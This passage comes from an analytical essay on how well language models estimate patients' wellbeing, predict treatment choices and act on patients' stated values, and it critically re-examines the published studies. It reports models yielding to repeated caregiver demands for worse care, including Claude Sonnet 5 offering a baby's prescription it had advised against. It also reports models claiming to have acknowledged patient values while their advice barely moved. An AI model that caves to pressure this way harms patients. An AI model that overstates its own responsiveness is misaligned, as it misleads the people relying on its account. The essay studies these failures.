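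The highest statistically reliable correlation between the models' estimates and people's own scores was 0.44. Loweimi and colleagues emphasise a correlation of 0.8, but they obtained it by excluding the fifth to a quarter of recordings on which the model was furthest off. Nobody could do that for a new patient without already knowing the patient's own score. The models also rated people as worse off than people rated themselves, with average estimates ranging from 53.7 to 86.2, compared with an average of 91.7 for people's own scores.

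A correlation of 0.44 from a minute or two of talk about something else is still fairly good. Researchers have learned less from social media posts. According to *The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness with social media text data*, older methods based on the words and topics in people's posts reached a correlation of 0.23 with happiness, the same as age, gender, income and education did. The correlation was 0.85 in *Beyond rating scales*, where people answered open questions about their wellbeing. Some of these differences come from the studies' different methods, but most probably arise because a model learns far more about people's wellbeing when they are trying to describe it. The social media study is the closer comparison for a family hoping to learn how the teacher was doing from her emails about rehearsal times.

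Doctors often need to know whether a patient is doing better or worse than before more than they need to know how she compares with other people. *Estimating Longitudinal Changes in Workday Happiness From Daily Report Texts Among Employees* tries to estimate such changes in happiness from the reports that employees write about their working day. The researchers trained a model at one company and tested it at another, which is harder than testing it on new people from the same company. A daily note from the teacher would suit this approach better than a single long letter.

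How people ask a question can also change a model's answer about feelings. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models how it would feel to win or lose between 20 pence and £12, on a scale from −50 to 50. When each amount came in a separate prompt, most models rated gains as more intense than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash put large wins at the top of the scale but large losses only about halfway down. People doing the same task rate gains and equal losses as about equally intense. When two of the models saw all the amounts together, their ratings became almost proportional to the money, and one rated losses as slightly more intense than gains.

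This study is a reason not to trust a single answer from a model, though these models were answering for themselves, so it doesn't measure how well they predict a user's feelings. If the teacher's daughter asks a model in separate conversations how her mother would feel after surgery and after radiation, she may get a different comparison than if she asks about both at once.

### Choosing between two lives

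Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) report a much more favourable result in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*. They wrote 28 life stories, each a few paragraphs long, and varied details such as income and age at death. Nearly 3,000 Americans read pairs of stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4 made the same choices after being told it was an adult American. In a sample pair, a married pastor who likes mountain biking dies of cancer at 79, and Mia, a folk singer who tours with her brothers, never marries and dies of meningitis at 73.

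Two people who saw the same pair of lives chose the same one 61% of the time. GPT-5.4's answer matched a given person's choice about 66% of the time when it answered immediately, and about 68% when it reasoned first. GPT-5.4's answer therefore predicts a person's choice better than another person's answer does.

A program can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without knowing anything about any individual, so this result does not by itself show that the program knows people better than they know each other. The arithmetic is the same as when normalized accuracy exceeds 1. If 80 of 100 people prefer life A, two of them picked at random will agree about 68% of the time, but a program that always answers A will agree with a random person 80% of the time. The program does better because it always gives the majority's answer, while one person in five does not.

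Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that, on average, about 80% of people do prefer the same life in each pair, and that GPT-5.4 identifies the majority's favourite in 86% to 92% of pairs. The percentages in the experiment were lower than in the example because people are inconsistent. When participants saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time. In the researchers' model, people follow their real preference about 70% of the time and otherwise choose at random.

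These estimates imply that a program that always named the majority's favourite would match a person's choice about 71% of the time. Knowing each person's own preference would raise that by about 14 percentage points, to 85%, and the rest would be noise. GPT-5.4 scores 68%, which a program could achieve without knowing anything about the person whose choice it is predicting.

The researchers also told GPT-5.4 each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, along with the person's ratings of eight statements about themselves. One was "I would rather die than live with debilitating pain." Another was about preferring a longer life with fewer luxuries to a shorter, more comfortable one, which is close to the choice in many of the stories. Agreement rose from 66% to 68% when GPT-5.4 answered at once, and fell from 68% to 67% when it reasoned first. The added information changed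 many of GPT-5.4's choices, but on the whole the new choices were no better.

Eight ratings give much less information about a person than a long interview, and people's attitudes may not predict their choices between such detailed stories very well. A regression on the same ratings would show whether they help predict those choices. Abdel Haq and colleagues write that they cannot establish the preferences of specific individuals. In the four explanations they print for the sample pair, GPT-5.4 leans towards the pastor each time, though a woman who has devoted her life to choirs might well choose Mia.

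GPT-5.4 also seemed to give more weight to a long life than people did. When it answered immediately, it weighted extra years relative to income 44% more than people did, though that difference could be due to chance. When it reasoned first, the difference was 126%, which is probably not due to chance. A model with this tendency would lean towards surgery for the teacher, regardless of what she had written about singing.

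Even if a model matched people's choices perfectly, that would not show which life is better to live, because the people choosing had not lived either one. If they all wrongly believed that dialysis makes life miserable, a model could match their choices only by making the same mistake. Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge that models may be reproducing people's biases, and suggest testing models on cases where researchers already know what the bias is. Dialysis would be a good first case. Researchers could ask a model how healthy people expect to feel on dialysis and how patients actually feel, and check whether its answers differ.

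### Correcting a forecast and leaving the choice alone

A model that accounted for the difference could help the teacher before she decides. If the evidence shows that people who have lost their larynx usually feel better a year later than they had expected, the model could give her that information and prompt her to consider whether it changes anything for her. Economists call this kind of help "soft" paternalism. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility in public policy* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes its aim as helping people avoid common errors without limiting their autonomy.

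It is hard to tell when a person is mistaken about what would be good for her. Riis and colleagues note that people value meaning, achievement and identity as well as mood, and may fear illness for those reasons. If the teacher refuses surgery because she expects to be miserable for the rest of her life, evidence about other patients' moods is directly relevant to her reason. But if she says that she would probably be cheerful enough but would no longer be someone who sings, the same evidence gives her no reason to change her mind. A model that kept reassuring her would be replacing her values with the assumption that only mood matters to wellbeing.

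A randomised trial could show whether a model can respect this distinction. Patients facing a serious operation would first write down how they expected to feel six months and a year later, which treatment they preferred and why. Some would then get the usual information, some a leaflet on how earlier patients had felt, and some a conversation with a model given their written account and the same leaflet. Everyone would then revise their forecasts and choose a treatment. Over the following year, the researchers would use beeps, as in the dialysis study, to prompt patients to report their moods, and would compare these reports with each patient's forecast for the treatment she chose.

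If patients who used the model made better forecasts than those who got only the leaflet, the model would have added something about the individual. The trial should include people who have recently lost a limb, because a model that told everyone they would adapt would do well with patients who feared the worst but badly with those who expected too much, whose hopes it would need to lower.

To detect whether a model was overriding patients, independent readers would sort the patients' original reasons into predictions about how they would feel and other commitments, without knowing what each patient chose. A model that corrects mistakes should mostly change the minds of patients who had predicted their feelings wrongly. If it changed the minds of just as many patients who had given other reasons, it would be steering them. In a separate experiment with invented illnesses, researchers could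 give the model false figures for half of the volunteers. If those volunteers changed their minds as often as the rest, even when their own records contradicted the figures, they would be responding more to the model's persuasiveness than to the evidence.

The researchers should also ask the model about each patient again a month later. If a patient had listened to the evidence and still refused the operation, the model should report her refusal and her own reasons, without adding that she would have agreed if she had understood.

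## How well models predict patients' treatment choices

After the choir teacher's stroke, someone has to choose between surgery and radiation for her. Without a model, that would probably be her daughter. So to be useful, a model only has to predict patients' choices correctly more often than relatives do, or help relatives predict them correctly more often.

### How often relatives are right

The usual estimate that relatives predict patients' treatment choices correctly 68% of the time comes from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006), which combined 16 studies of 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients imagined being unable to decide, for instance in a coma after a major stroke, and said whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator or resuscitation. The surrogates separately predicted the patients' answers. Surrogates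 chosen by the patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and those who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate than those who hadn't.

Later research also mostly finds that talking with patients helps surrogates less than one would hope. According to *I Wish I Knew*, surrogates who have discussed treatment with the patient are less likely to say they don't know what the patient wants, but may be no more likely to be right. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median surrogate accuracy of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. However, in one small study it includes, surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient discuss values with a researcher.

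The 68% is a raw score that doesn't account for patients who would give a different answer later. In addition, more than 90% of the scenarios were about treatments that save or sustain life, so the figure is weak evidence about a choice like the teacher's, between two treatments that might both cure her.

As with digital twins, we also need to know how well someone could predict choices without knowing anything about the patient. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), the same three researchers used opinion surveys to write a single rule for all patients. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that otherwise they don't. Surrogates knew the patients well but had no measurable advantage over this rule. In the scenarios where the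 two could be compared, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. (Surrogates probably did better here than in the full review because many of these scenarios were easier.) Where a scenario gave no odds, the researchers had to judge whether its wording was hopeful, so there is some room for error in the comparison.

A study of stroke decisions, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, gives little reason to think that relatives are better than the rule at spotting patients with unusual wishes. Of 200 patients, 195 said they would want a clot-dissolving drug rather than no treatment. Their surrogates were right 96% of the time, but predicting that everyone wanted the drug would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused. Over four such questions, their average accuracy was 76.5%, but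 their agreement with patients scored between −0.02 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A model could therefore beat 68% without knowing anything about the teacher. Whether it understands her depends on how much better it predicts her choices than a rule of this kind does.

### A P4 trained on medical dilemmas

In August 2026, researchers reported a test of a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) that learns a patient's preferences by presenting medical dilemmas. In the test, with 12 patients and their surrogates, the model correctly predicted 81.7% of the patients' choices. Surrogates correctly predicted 55.0% on their own and 61.7% with the model's help.

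These percentages would fit 60 choices, five for each patient, of which the model got 49 right, the surrogates 33, and the assisted surrogates 37. If so, the model's accuracy on other patients could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 89%. The real uncertainty is greater, because five choices by one person provide less information than five choices by different people. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap between the model and the unaided surrogates, but it could easily produce the assisted surrogates' four extra right answers.

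The surrogates' accuracy was well below the 68% in the review. If each dilemma had two options, they did little better than chance. One explanation is that the dilemmas were hard. If they divided patients, common sense about what most patients want wouldn't have helped much, and the model's 81.7% would be impressive. Alternatively, these 12 surrogates may have known the patients less well than most relatives do, in which case the model's lead would shrink in a larger study.

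The model had also learned from the patients' answers to dilemmas. Unless the surrogates had read the same answers, the comparison can't show how much of the model's advantage came from having better information and how much from using it better. The teacher's daughter might do far better than 55% if she could first read what her mother had decided in a dozen similar cases and why. Researchers could easily test this by giving the surrogates the patients' answers.

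Adding patients' decisions and free text to ratings of their values raised the model's accuracy by 15 points, which may be the most informative result. If the teacher rated both her voice and her family 10 out of 10, the ratings wouldn't show which she would give up for the other, but her decision in a dilemma would. The gain fits the earlier finding that digital twins do best when people have already said something closely related to the new question. But because the decisions and free text were added together, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the patients' words.

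### Why the model helped the surrogates so little

If the surrogates had copied the model, they would also have scored 81.7%. With its help, they closed only about a quarter of the gap between their unaided score and the model's. Assuming there were 60 choices, the model was right and the assisted surrogate gave a different answer in at least 12 of them. Starke and Jox had predicted that few relatives would dare to overrule a P4 that had proved more accurate than them. These surrogates often overruled one, though nobody's life depended on their answers and they may not have known how accurate the model was.

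Some relatives may not think their job is to predict what the patient would choose. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 surrogates, people who had made decisions for patients. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, not on what the patient would have chosen. A common theme was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made. An accurate prediction gives people who hold this view little reason to change their decision.

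Others try to follow the patient's wishes but bring in their own. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates believed they should respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. Some of their errors may have come from being more or less willing than their partner to take risks. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes a study in which surrogates' own values and assumptions about life with dementia also seemed to affect what they recommended. If the teacher's daughter cannot bear the thought of losing her mother, a prediction of "radiation, 80%" is unlikely to sway her, though her mother's own words might.

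### Working out preferences from earlier choices

Other researchers have tested models on much larger sets of choices, though the patients were simulated. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues generated 50 synthetic patients from the choices of real patients with a history of cancer. In a discrete choice experiment, each synthetic patient chose 48 times between two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of surviving long term, limits on health and cost to the patient.

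GPT-4 saw 28 of a patient's choices and predicted the other 20. It was right 70.5% of the time, and more often when the two treatments were clearly different. When the researchers varied the number of examples, accuracy was 53% with five, which is hardly better than guessing, and 64% with ten, after which it levelled off. (It is hard to square a plateau near 64% with 70.5% from 28 examples, so there was probably some slow improvement after ten.)

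Cheng and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is about as accurate as surrogates. In an earlier conference abstract, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* (2025), they said it surpassed caregivers, whose typical accuracy they put at 50%. GPT-4's accuracy was 70.5% in both, but it looks far better against the lower benchmark. Neither comparison is very informative, because no surrogate answered the questions GPT-4 was given.

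*Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), a follow-up, describes the earlier kind of data as homogeneous, meaning that the patients wanted much the same things. If so, GPT-4 could have learned their general preferences from any one of them. The follow-up therefore simulated 605 patients who differed in what they cared about when accepting a donated kidney. Each made six choices between two kidneys, based on how long the kidney would work normally, how long it would work poorly, and how long they would wait for it. GPT-4 predicted one of a patient's six choices. It was right 75.5% of the time after seeing one of the others, 78.2% after three and 80.0% after five.

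Seeing four more choices improved accuracy only slightly, and the 75.5% accuracy after one choice can't owe much to knowledge of the individual, because most people would rather have a kidney sooner and have it work for longer. If GPT-4 would have scored 72% without seeing any of a patient's choices (an invented figure), seeing five would have added eight points. GPT-4's average stated confidence was close to its accuracy, at about 76 out of 100 after one choice and 79 after three or five. These averages don't show whether it was less confident about the patients it got wrong, which a family would need to know.

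Synthetic patients are also much simpler than real ones. In the kidney study, each consisted of a weight for each feature of the kidney, plus some random variation. They had nothing corresponding to a personal detail such as a husband who likes being read to. GPT-4 had to infer the weights from choices, a task suited to ordinary statistics that uses none of the patient's own words.

Language models may not be the best tool for predicting patients' treatment choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, which is a moral judgment about others rather than a choice about their own care. Seeing 20 of a person's earlier answers improved language models' predictions of that person's other answers little or not at all. A small neural network trained on the same 20 answers reached 82% accuracy, so the answers contained plenty of information about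 the person that the language models failed to use.

Surrogates in intensive care often have to decide quickly and under stress. In *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, Nolan, Balch and colleagues used simulated cases to explore whether models could take a patient's values into account when advising surrogates and doctors. Simulated cases can show whether advice fits the values written into them, but not whether it matches what a real patient would have chosen.

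*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of older people. The researchers built three versions of a predictor that uses standard machine learning instead of a language model. The first had only demographic facts, the second had the kind of data found in health records, and the third had more information about the person's own preferences. The same design would work well for testing a P4. The difference in performance between the first and third versions measures how much a person's preferences add, and a language model that reads the teacher's letters should have to outperform both.

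### Fifteen people in Singapore

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) tested a planning agent in a way closer to how a family might use one. In Singapore, 15 people aged 41 to 68 trained the agent, which was based on GPT-4o, to speak for them. They selected the activities and goals of care that mattered to them, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. Then they said whether they would want CPR, the attempt to restart a stopped heart, in each of five scenarios. These ranged from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives who disagree.

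Sim and colleagues report 86.7% agreement between the participants and the agent. The participants did answer first. In each round they recorded a choice and their reasons, and only then clicked to see what the agent recommended. But the 86.7% is how often they said they agreed after reading the recommendation and the reasons for it. The choices they had already made give a lower figure:

| Comparison | Out of 75 choices |
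|---|---|
| Participant agreed after reading the recommendation | 65 (86.7%) |
| Recommendation matched the choice already made | 56 (74.7%) |
| Most common answer in each scenario, given to everyone | 53 (70.7%) |

The agent correctly predicted only three more choices than giving the majority's answer for everyone would have, although that would have required knowing the majority's answer in advance.

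The agent also seems to have reached most of its answers by repeating the participant's previous choice. From the second scenario on, its prompt included what the participant had said in the round before, and it repeated the previous choice in 57 of these 60 recommendations. A rule that always did so would have been right 43 times, and the agent was right 44 times. The new scenario changed the participant's answer in 17 cases, and the agent anticipated only two of those changes. One participant complained that the agent was "just very agreeable".

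On the functional view, a system that understands rather than copies is still right when circumstances change, and this agent did badly on that test. Sim and colleagues built it to learn how people would want to use such a tool, so it is unfair to judge it as a finished predictor. It ran on an old model and saw only the most recent round. But NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, which describes a P4 now under development in Singapore, cites the 86.7% as agreement with an early prototype, and a reader could easily mistake that for predictive accuracy.

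Nine participants agreed with a recommendation that was the opposite of what they had just chosen. If people form preferences in conversation, these may be the cases where the agent was most useful. One woman said she didn't know how to speak for herself, but the bot gave her words for what she was feeling. The agent may also have steered participants towards its recommendation. *Impact of Large Language Model-Generated versus Clinician-Generated Advice on Resuscitation Preferences* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with advanced cancer patients in an emergency department, found that a model's advice influenced patients' preferences no less than clinicians' advice did. Agreement after the fact therefore measures persuasion as well as prediction. Asking the nine again a week later, without showing them the agent's text, would help to tell whether they had learned something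 about themselves.

A model can correctly predict whether a patient would accept a treatment but misunderstand why. One widowed mother chose CPR in four of the five scenarios, though she knew that it often fails. She wanted her children to know that they had tried, so that they would not feel guilty. A model could predict her answers by assuming that she wanted to live as long as possible, but it would then badly mispredict her choice about a treatment that would prolong her life and burden her children.

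### From an imagined choice to a real one

All of these studies except the emergency trial use imagined or simulated choices, because nobody can ask patients what they want once they are unable to decide.

People fill in what a scenario leaves out. A participant in Singapore said she would say yes to CPR if nobody described the suffering, because she would assume that she returned to normal. She would say no if she was going to end up on a tube in intensive care until she died. A model that correctly predicts her yes has predicted her answer to a vague question, whereas the teacher's doctors would be asking about a particular tumour and stroke, and about that morning's scan.

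Healthy people also tend to overestimate how miserable an illness would make them, so some who would refuse a treatment now would accept it once they were ill. But illness doesn't always make people more accepting. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which most of the seriously ill patients considered needing a breathing tube, or needing care from others, to be as bad as death or worse. A predictor trained on healthy volunteers could therefore underestimate or overestimate patients' willingness to accept treatment, and further tests on healthy volunteers would not reveal the error.

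People's preferences can also change with their circumstances. Another participant in Singapore, whose children had grown up, said that she could now let nature take its course, and contrasted herself with a mother of young children. A model that perfectly predicted the answers the participant would have given fifteen years earlier might be wrong about what she wants today.

Relatives' scores on questionnaires may also overstate how accurate they are in real decisions. One man knew that his mother wanted a quiet death, but in her last hours he panicked and told the doctor something else. On a questionnaire, he would have counted as an accurate surrogate. If stress makes relatives less accurate in real decisions, as Shalowitz and colleagues suspect, a model that only matches their questionnaire scores could be more accurate than they are in an emergency, provided that someone described the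 emergency to it correctly.

### A trial with real decisions

A convincing trial would use real decisions by patients who can still make them. Researchers would recruit seriously ill people who must choose a treatment within a few weeks. Each patient would give an interview, respond to some dilemmas and, if willing, hand over letters and messages. Before the patient decided, the researchers would collect predictions and seal them so that neither the patient nor the doctors could see them.

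The researchers would randomly assign relatives to predict the patient's choice unaided, after reading the patient's answers and letters, or after reading these and seeing the model's prediction. For every patient, they would record the choice that most patients in the same medical situation make. They would also record what the model predicted from demographic facts alone, from the patient's own material, and from another patient's material labelled with this patient's name. If the teacher took part, the trial would show whether the model predicted her choice better from her letters than from a stranger's, and whether it did better with her letters than her daughter did.

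Twelve pairs would be far too few to reliably detect an improvement from 68% to 78%. For an 80% chance of detecting it, each group of relatives would need about 300 patients making one decision each. The main reason to build a P4 is to help patients who choose differently from the majority. If only one patient in five did so, each group would need 1,500 patients to include 300 of them. A study would need fewer patients if it used decisions on which they are almost evenly divided, since guessing the majority's choice would then be right only about half the time.

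After deciding, each patient would also say what they would have chosen if one fact had been different, such as a smaller gap in survival. The researchers would score predictions of that answer too. The second choice would be imagined, but the patient would have just thought hard about a real one. A model that had learned only which treatment the teacher leaned towards would often fail to predict the point at which she would change her mind.

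We would learn less from the trial about patients who have already lost the capacity to decide. Some people lose it for a few days, for instance under sedation. It would be worth asking them afterwards whether they got the treatment they would have wanted, but those who died could not answer, and survivors may approve of whatever kept them alive. Following the original participants would also help. If the teacher chose radiation in March, with her reasons on record, and a stroke in June left her unable to decide, her family and doctors could compare a new prediction with a recent, considered decision about the same disease.

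The researchers should also check what treatment patients received. In one study cited in the review of very old patients, the orders in the medical record agreed with patients' stated preferences for end-of-life care only 30.2% of the time. Those patients had already said what they wanted, so a better prediction would not have helped them.

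## Whether models act on the values patients state

A model that accurately predicts what the choir teacher would choose might still give her the advice it gives everyone. Suppose she tells a model that she would rather have five good years than eight hard ones. It might acknowledge that quality of life matters to her, then recommend surgery for the same reasons it would have given if she had said nothing. Comparing its advice with and without her statement would show whether it acted on her values or only repeated them.

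### One sentence added to a case

Basu (2026) made this comparison in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, using two short cases based on the notes of US health workers. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no regular doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each case had 13 versions. One said the patient had stated no preferences, and each of the other 12 added one sentence from the patient. These sentences gave opposite views on six subjects: quality versus length of life, risk, cost, natural or conventional treatment, how demanding the treatment could be, and how much the patient wanted to decide alone. Four models answered every version once, for a total of 104 trials.

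The models recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive their own recommendation was, from 1 (most conservative) to 5. They also had to state whether they had acknowledged the patient's values. They said they had every time, but their ratings moved only modestly:

| Model | Rating with no stated values | Average shift, in points | Shift as a share of 4 points | Shifts in the expected direction |
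|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 75% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.18 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.27 | 100% |

(The paper's text also puts the shifts at 3% to 7% of the maximum, which doesn't fit these figures.)

For example, GPT-5.2 rated its advice at 4 in the heart case and 3 in the cancer case when the patient had stated no preferences. When the patient said that quality of life mattered more than length of life, the ratings moved by an average of 1 point (1 / 4 = 0.25). When the patient wanted to live as long as possible despite the side effects, the ratings moved by an average of half a point, so one changed by a point and the other stayed the same.

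Dividing by 4 understates the shifts, because a rating can move 4 points only if it starts at 1 or 5. A rating that starts at 2 can fall by 1 or rise by 3. Basu expected four of the sentences to lower the rating and four to raise it, so a rating can move at most 2 points on average in the expected direction, wherever it starts. On those eight sentences, the models' ratings moved by about 0.7 to 1.2 points, between a third and three fifths of that maximum.

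The models failed to shift in the expected direction seven times. In six of these the rating did not change, so the models moved the wrong way only once. Some of the unchanged ratings may have been right. Gemini's advice was already conservative, at 2, before the patient asked for fewer side effects. DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 3 to 1, the lowest possible rating, after the same request, and that may have been too far. A larger shift isn't necessarily better, because Basu did not have doctors or patients judge how much the advice should change.

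The ratings are also a crude measure. The models rated themselves, on a scale that nobody has checked against doctors' judgments. GPT-5.2's rating didn't change when a patient asked to hear every option and decide alone, but the right response to that request is to present more options, which needn't make the advice more or less aggressive. The models also said they had acknowledged the patient's values, but this is weak evidence because they were instructed to work any stated values into their reasoning.

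Basu then tried six ways of making GPT-5.2 more responsive, using only the heart case. Without them, its ratings moved by a total of 8 points over the 12 sentences. Telling it to list the patient's values before answering reduced the total to 7. Four other methods each raised it to 11: making the model score each treatment against several criteria, making it report its own default priorities, showing it examples of how values should change advice, and making it explain what it would recommend to a patient with the opposite values. The first two of these also produced one more shift in the expected direction, out of eight. The sixth method used a second prompt to criticise the recommendation, but the model never revised its answer, so nothing improved. None of the differences was statistically significant, and with one case and one answer per sentence, only a very large effect could have reached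 significance.

### The priorities a model starts with

Basu's models gave different advice before any patient had stated a value, so some would have to change their advice more than others to follow the teacher's stated values. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) tried to measure models' own priorities. They gave 12 models and 25 US physicians 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options and a statement of what the patient, or the person speaking for the patient, wants. In one, the parents of a very premature baby with severe bleeding in the brain want all treatment to continue, but several staff members think the procedures have become disproportionate.

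The researchers labelled each option by whether it promotes, violates or does not affect each of four values common in medical ethics: autonomy (letting patients decide about their own care), beneficence (doing what is medically best for them), nonmaleficence (not causing harm that a doctor could have foreseen) and justice (treating patients fairly). They then used a regression to estimate how much weight each value carried in a model's or physician's choices across all 50 cases, and converted these weights into shares that add up to 100%.

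Autonomy's share was 43.7% for the physicians as a group, but 6.1% to 12.8% for GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The other eight models' shares were within the range for individual physicians.

Suppose one treatment promotes a patient's medical interest but violates her wishes, another does the reverse, and the two are otherwise equal. GPT-5.2's shares were 67.6% for beneficence and 6.1% for autonomy, so the paper's formula gives log-odds of 2 × 0.262 × ln(67.6 / 6.1) = 1.26 for the treatment she doesn't want, where 0.262 is a scaling constant. That is a probability of about 78%, which means GPT-5.2 would follow her wishes about 22% of the time, not 6.1%. For the physicians, the same calculation gives a probability of at most 53% for the treatment she doesn't want. Chandak and colleagues later tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose share for autonomy was 12.0%.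 This is about twice as high as GPT-5.2's, but it lowers the probability only from 78% to 71%.

The physicians often disagreed with one another. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70% of their votes. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases. If the teacher's surgeon gives too little weight to her wishes, she can see another surgeon, but asking the same model again would probably get her the same advice.

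The researchers also rewrote the phrases that expressed values and tested three models on the results. The models changed their recommendation about 3% of the time when they answered the original case again, less than 9% of the time when the researchers reworded a phrase but kept its meaning, and 23% of the time when they reversed its meaning, for instance by making a patient prefer the other treatment. The models therefore responded to what the phrases meant, but most recommendations stayed the same even after a reversal. Some should have stayed the same, since other considerations can outweigh a patient's preference, and not every phrase was about the patient's wishes. Without physicians' answers to the reversed cases, we can't tell how many recommendations should have changed.

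The exact shares are uncertain. When eight physicians labelled the options again, they agreed with each other on only 59% of the labels. With the new labels, six of the 12 models had a different top value, although GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the furthest from the physicians. The 25 physicians were volunteers, mainly from academic hospitals, and what they would do isn't necessarily what the teacher would want.

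### Wishes left out of the summary

The models in both studies read the patient's wishes in the case itself. In a hospital, a model may work from a summary of an earlier consultation, which another model may have written. If that summary leaves out that the teacher reads to her husband in the evenings, the model giving advice cannot take this into account.

Lizarazo Jimenez, Claros and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization*, asked ten patients and eight clinicians in England what a summary should record about a patient's life. The patients and clinicians named daily routines, sources of support, recent troubles, preferences about care, and what gives the patient's life meaning. Some of the older patients linked that meaning to medical decisions, such as not wanting resuscitation. Clinicians then wrote reference summaries of real consultations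 about atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, and five small open language models summarised 72 of the same consultations.

All but one of the consultations contained some of this personal information. They covered 3.6 such topics on average, while the best model's summaries covered 0.8, and 35 of the 72 summaries covered none. Two reviewers compared each summary with the clinicians' version without knowing which was which. On a scale from −5 (the clinicians' summary is much better) to +5, the model scored −4.0 for its coverage of what mattered to the patient. It was rated only slightly worse than the clinicians for completeness and fluency (−0.6 each), so a doctor reading one of its summaries might not suspect that anything was missing.

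The researchers had written the prompt to match the clinicians' guidelines, so the models had instructions on what to include. But the largest model had only about eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which is very small by current standards. Privacy rules kept the researchers from sending the recordings to outside companies. A leading model might do much better, though hospitals with similar rules might not be able to use it.

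### When someone else does the talking

Models can also make the opposite mistake and defer to whoever is speaking. After the teacher's stroke, that person would be her daughter. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 450 cases in which someone asks for advice about an older parent, a child or an animal. Each case paired an action supported by a guideline or professional reference with a worse alternative. In some conversations a simulated caregiver asked neutral questions, and in others kept asking for the worse alternative for up to five turns. Another model judged whether the advice was still appropriate.

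All the models except the small Qwen 3 8B gave appropriate first answers to neutral questions in 88% to 96% of cases. Requests for the worse alternative then made them 10.0 to 51.1 percentage points more likely to switch to inappropriate care than neutral follow-up did. Claude Sonnet 5 was affected most. It had switched in 7.1% of cases by its first answer, 42.0% after one more message and 70.2% by the fifth turn, compared with 19.3% in neutral conversations.

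In one of these conversations, a parent wanted acid-reducing medicine for a healthy baby who often spat up. Claude Sonnet 5 advised against it. The parent asked again without reporting any new symptoms. The model repeated that the medicine carried risks and would not settle the diagnosis, but offered to write the prescription anyway.

Two medical trainees reviewed a sample of 30 pairs of conversations. They also found more switching when the caregiver asked for the worse alternative, but the difference was 20.0 points for one trainee and 16.7 for the other, compared with 46.7 for the judging model. The judging model had missed some bad advice in the neutral conversations. With only 30 pairs, differences of the size the trainees found could be due to chance.

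For 112 of the cases about older people, Mishra and colleagues also had the patient ask for the worse alternative. Requests from the patient raised switching by 35.4 points, and requests from the patient's adult child raised it by nearly the same amount, 33.4 points. Who is asking should matter, because a patient who understands the alternatives may choose the worse treatment for herself, but her son can't claim that right on her behalf. A doctor who goes along with the patient may be respecting her autonomy, although the researchers count this as a failure. When the son or daughter asked for the worse alternative, the models rarely tried to find out what the patient wanted. They asked, or suggested checking, in 12.6% of the answers that first gave inappropriate advice, and in 17.5% of the final answers when the advice stayed appropriate.

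Adding an instruction to put the patient's care first helped somewhat. In the cases about children, Claude Sonnet 5's switching rate fell from 64.8% to 48.4%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell only from 37.3% to 34.5%.

The study measures whether advice is medically appropriate, so it doesn't show how often models override something the patient has said. It does suggest why a model might respond weakly to a patient's values and strongly to a relative's demands. A relative names the treatment they want, but the model has to work out what the patient's values imply. The caregivers also repeated their demands, and most of the switching happened after the first answer. In the teacher's case, her daughter can ask for radiation five times in ten minutes, even though the teacher's own values may appear only in one letter from last winter.

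### Misunderstanding a value or giving it too little weight

If a model's advice ignores what the teacher said, the model may have misunderstood her, or it may have understood her and given her values too little weight. If it misunderstood her, reading more of her letters or asking her a question might help. If it understood her, more letters won't help, and its developers would have to change its instructions or training.

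Much of the evidence suggests that the models' failures come from how they weigh considerations. Claude Sonnet 5 explained why the baby shouldn't have the medicine, then offered to prescribe it. When Basu's models failed, they usually left their ratings unchanged and rarely moved them in the wrong direction. In Chandak and colleagues' study, the models mentioned an average of 86% of the values at stake in their explanations, counting both sides equally, even though their decisions hardly varied. This last finding is weaker evidence, because a model can mention a value without it affecting the decision.

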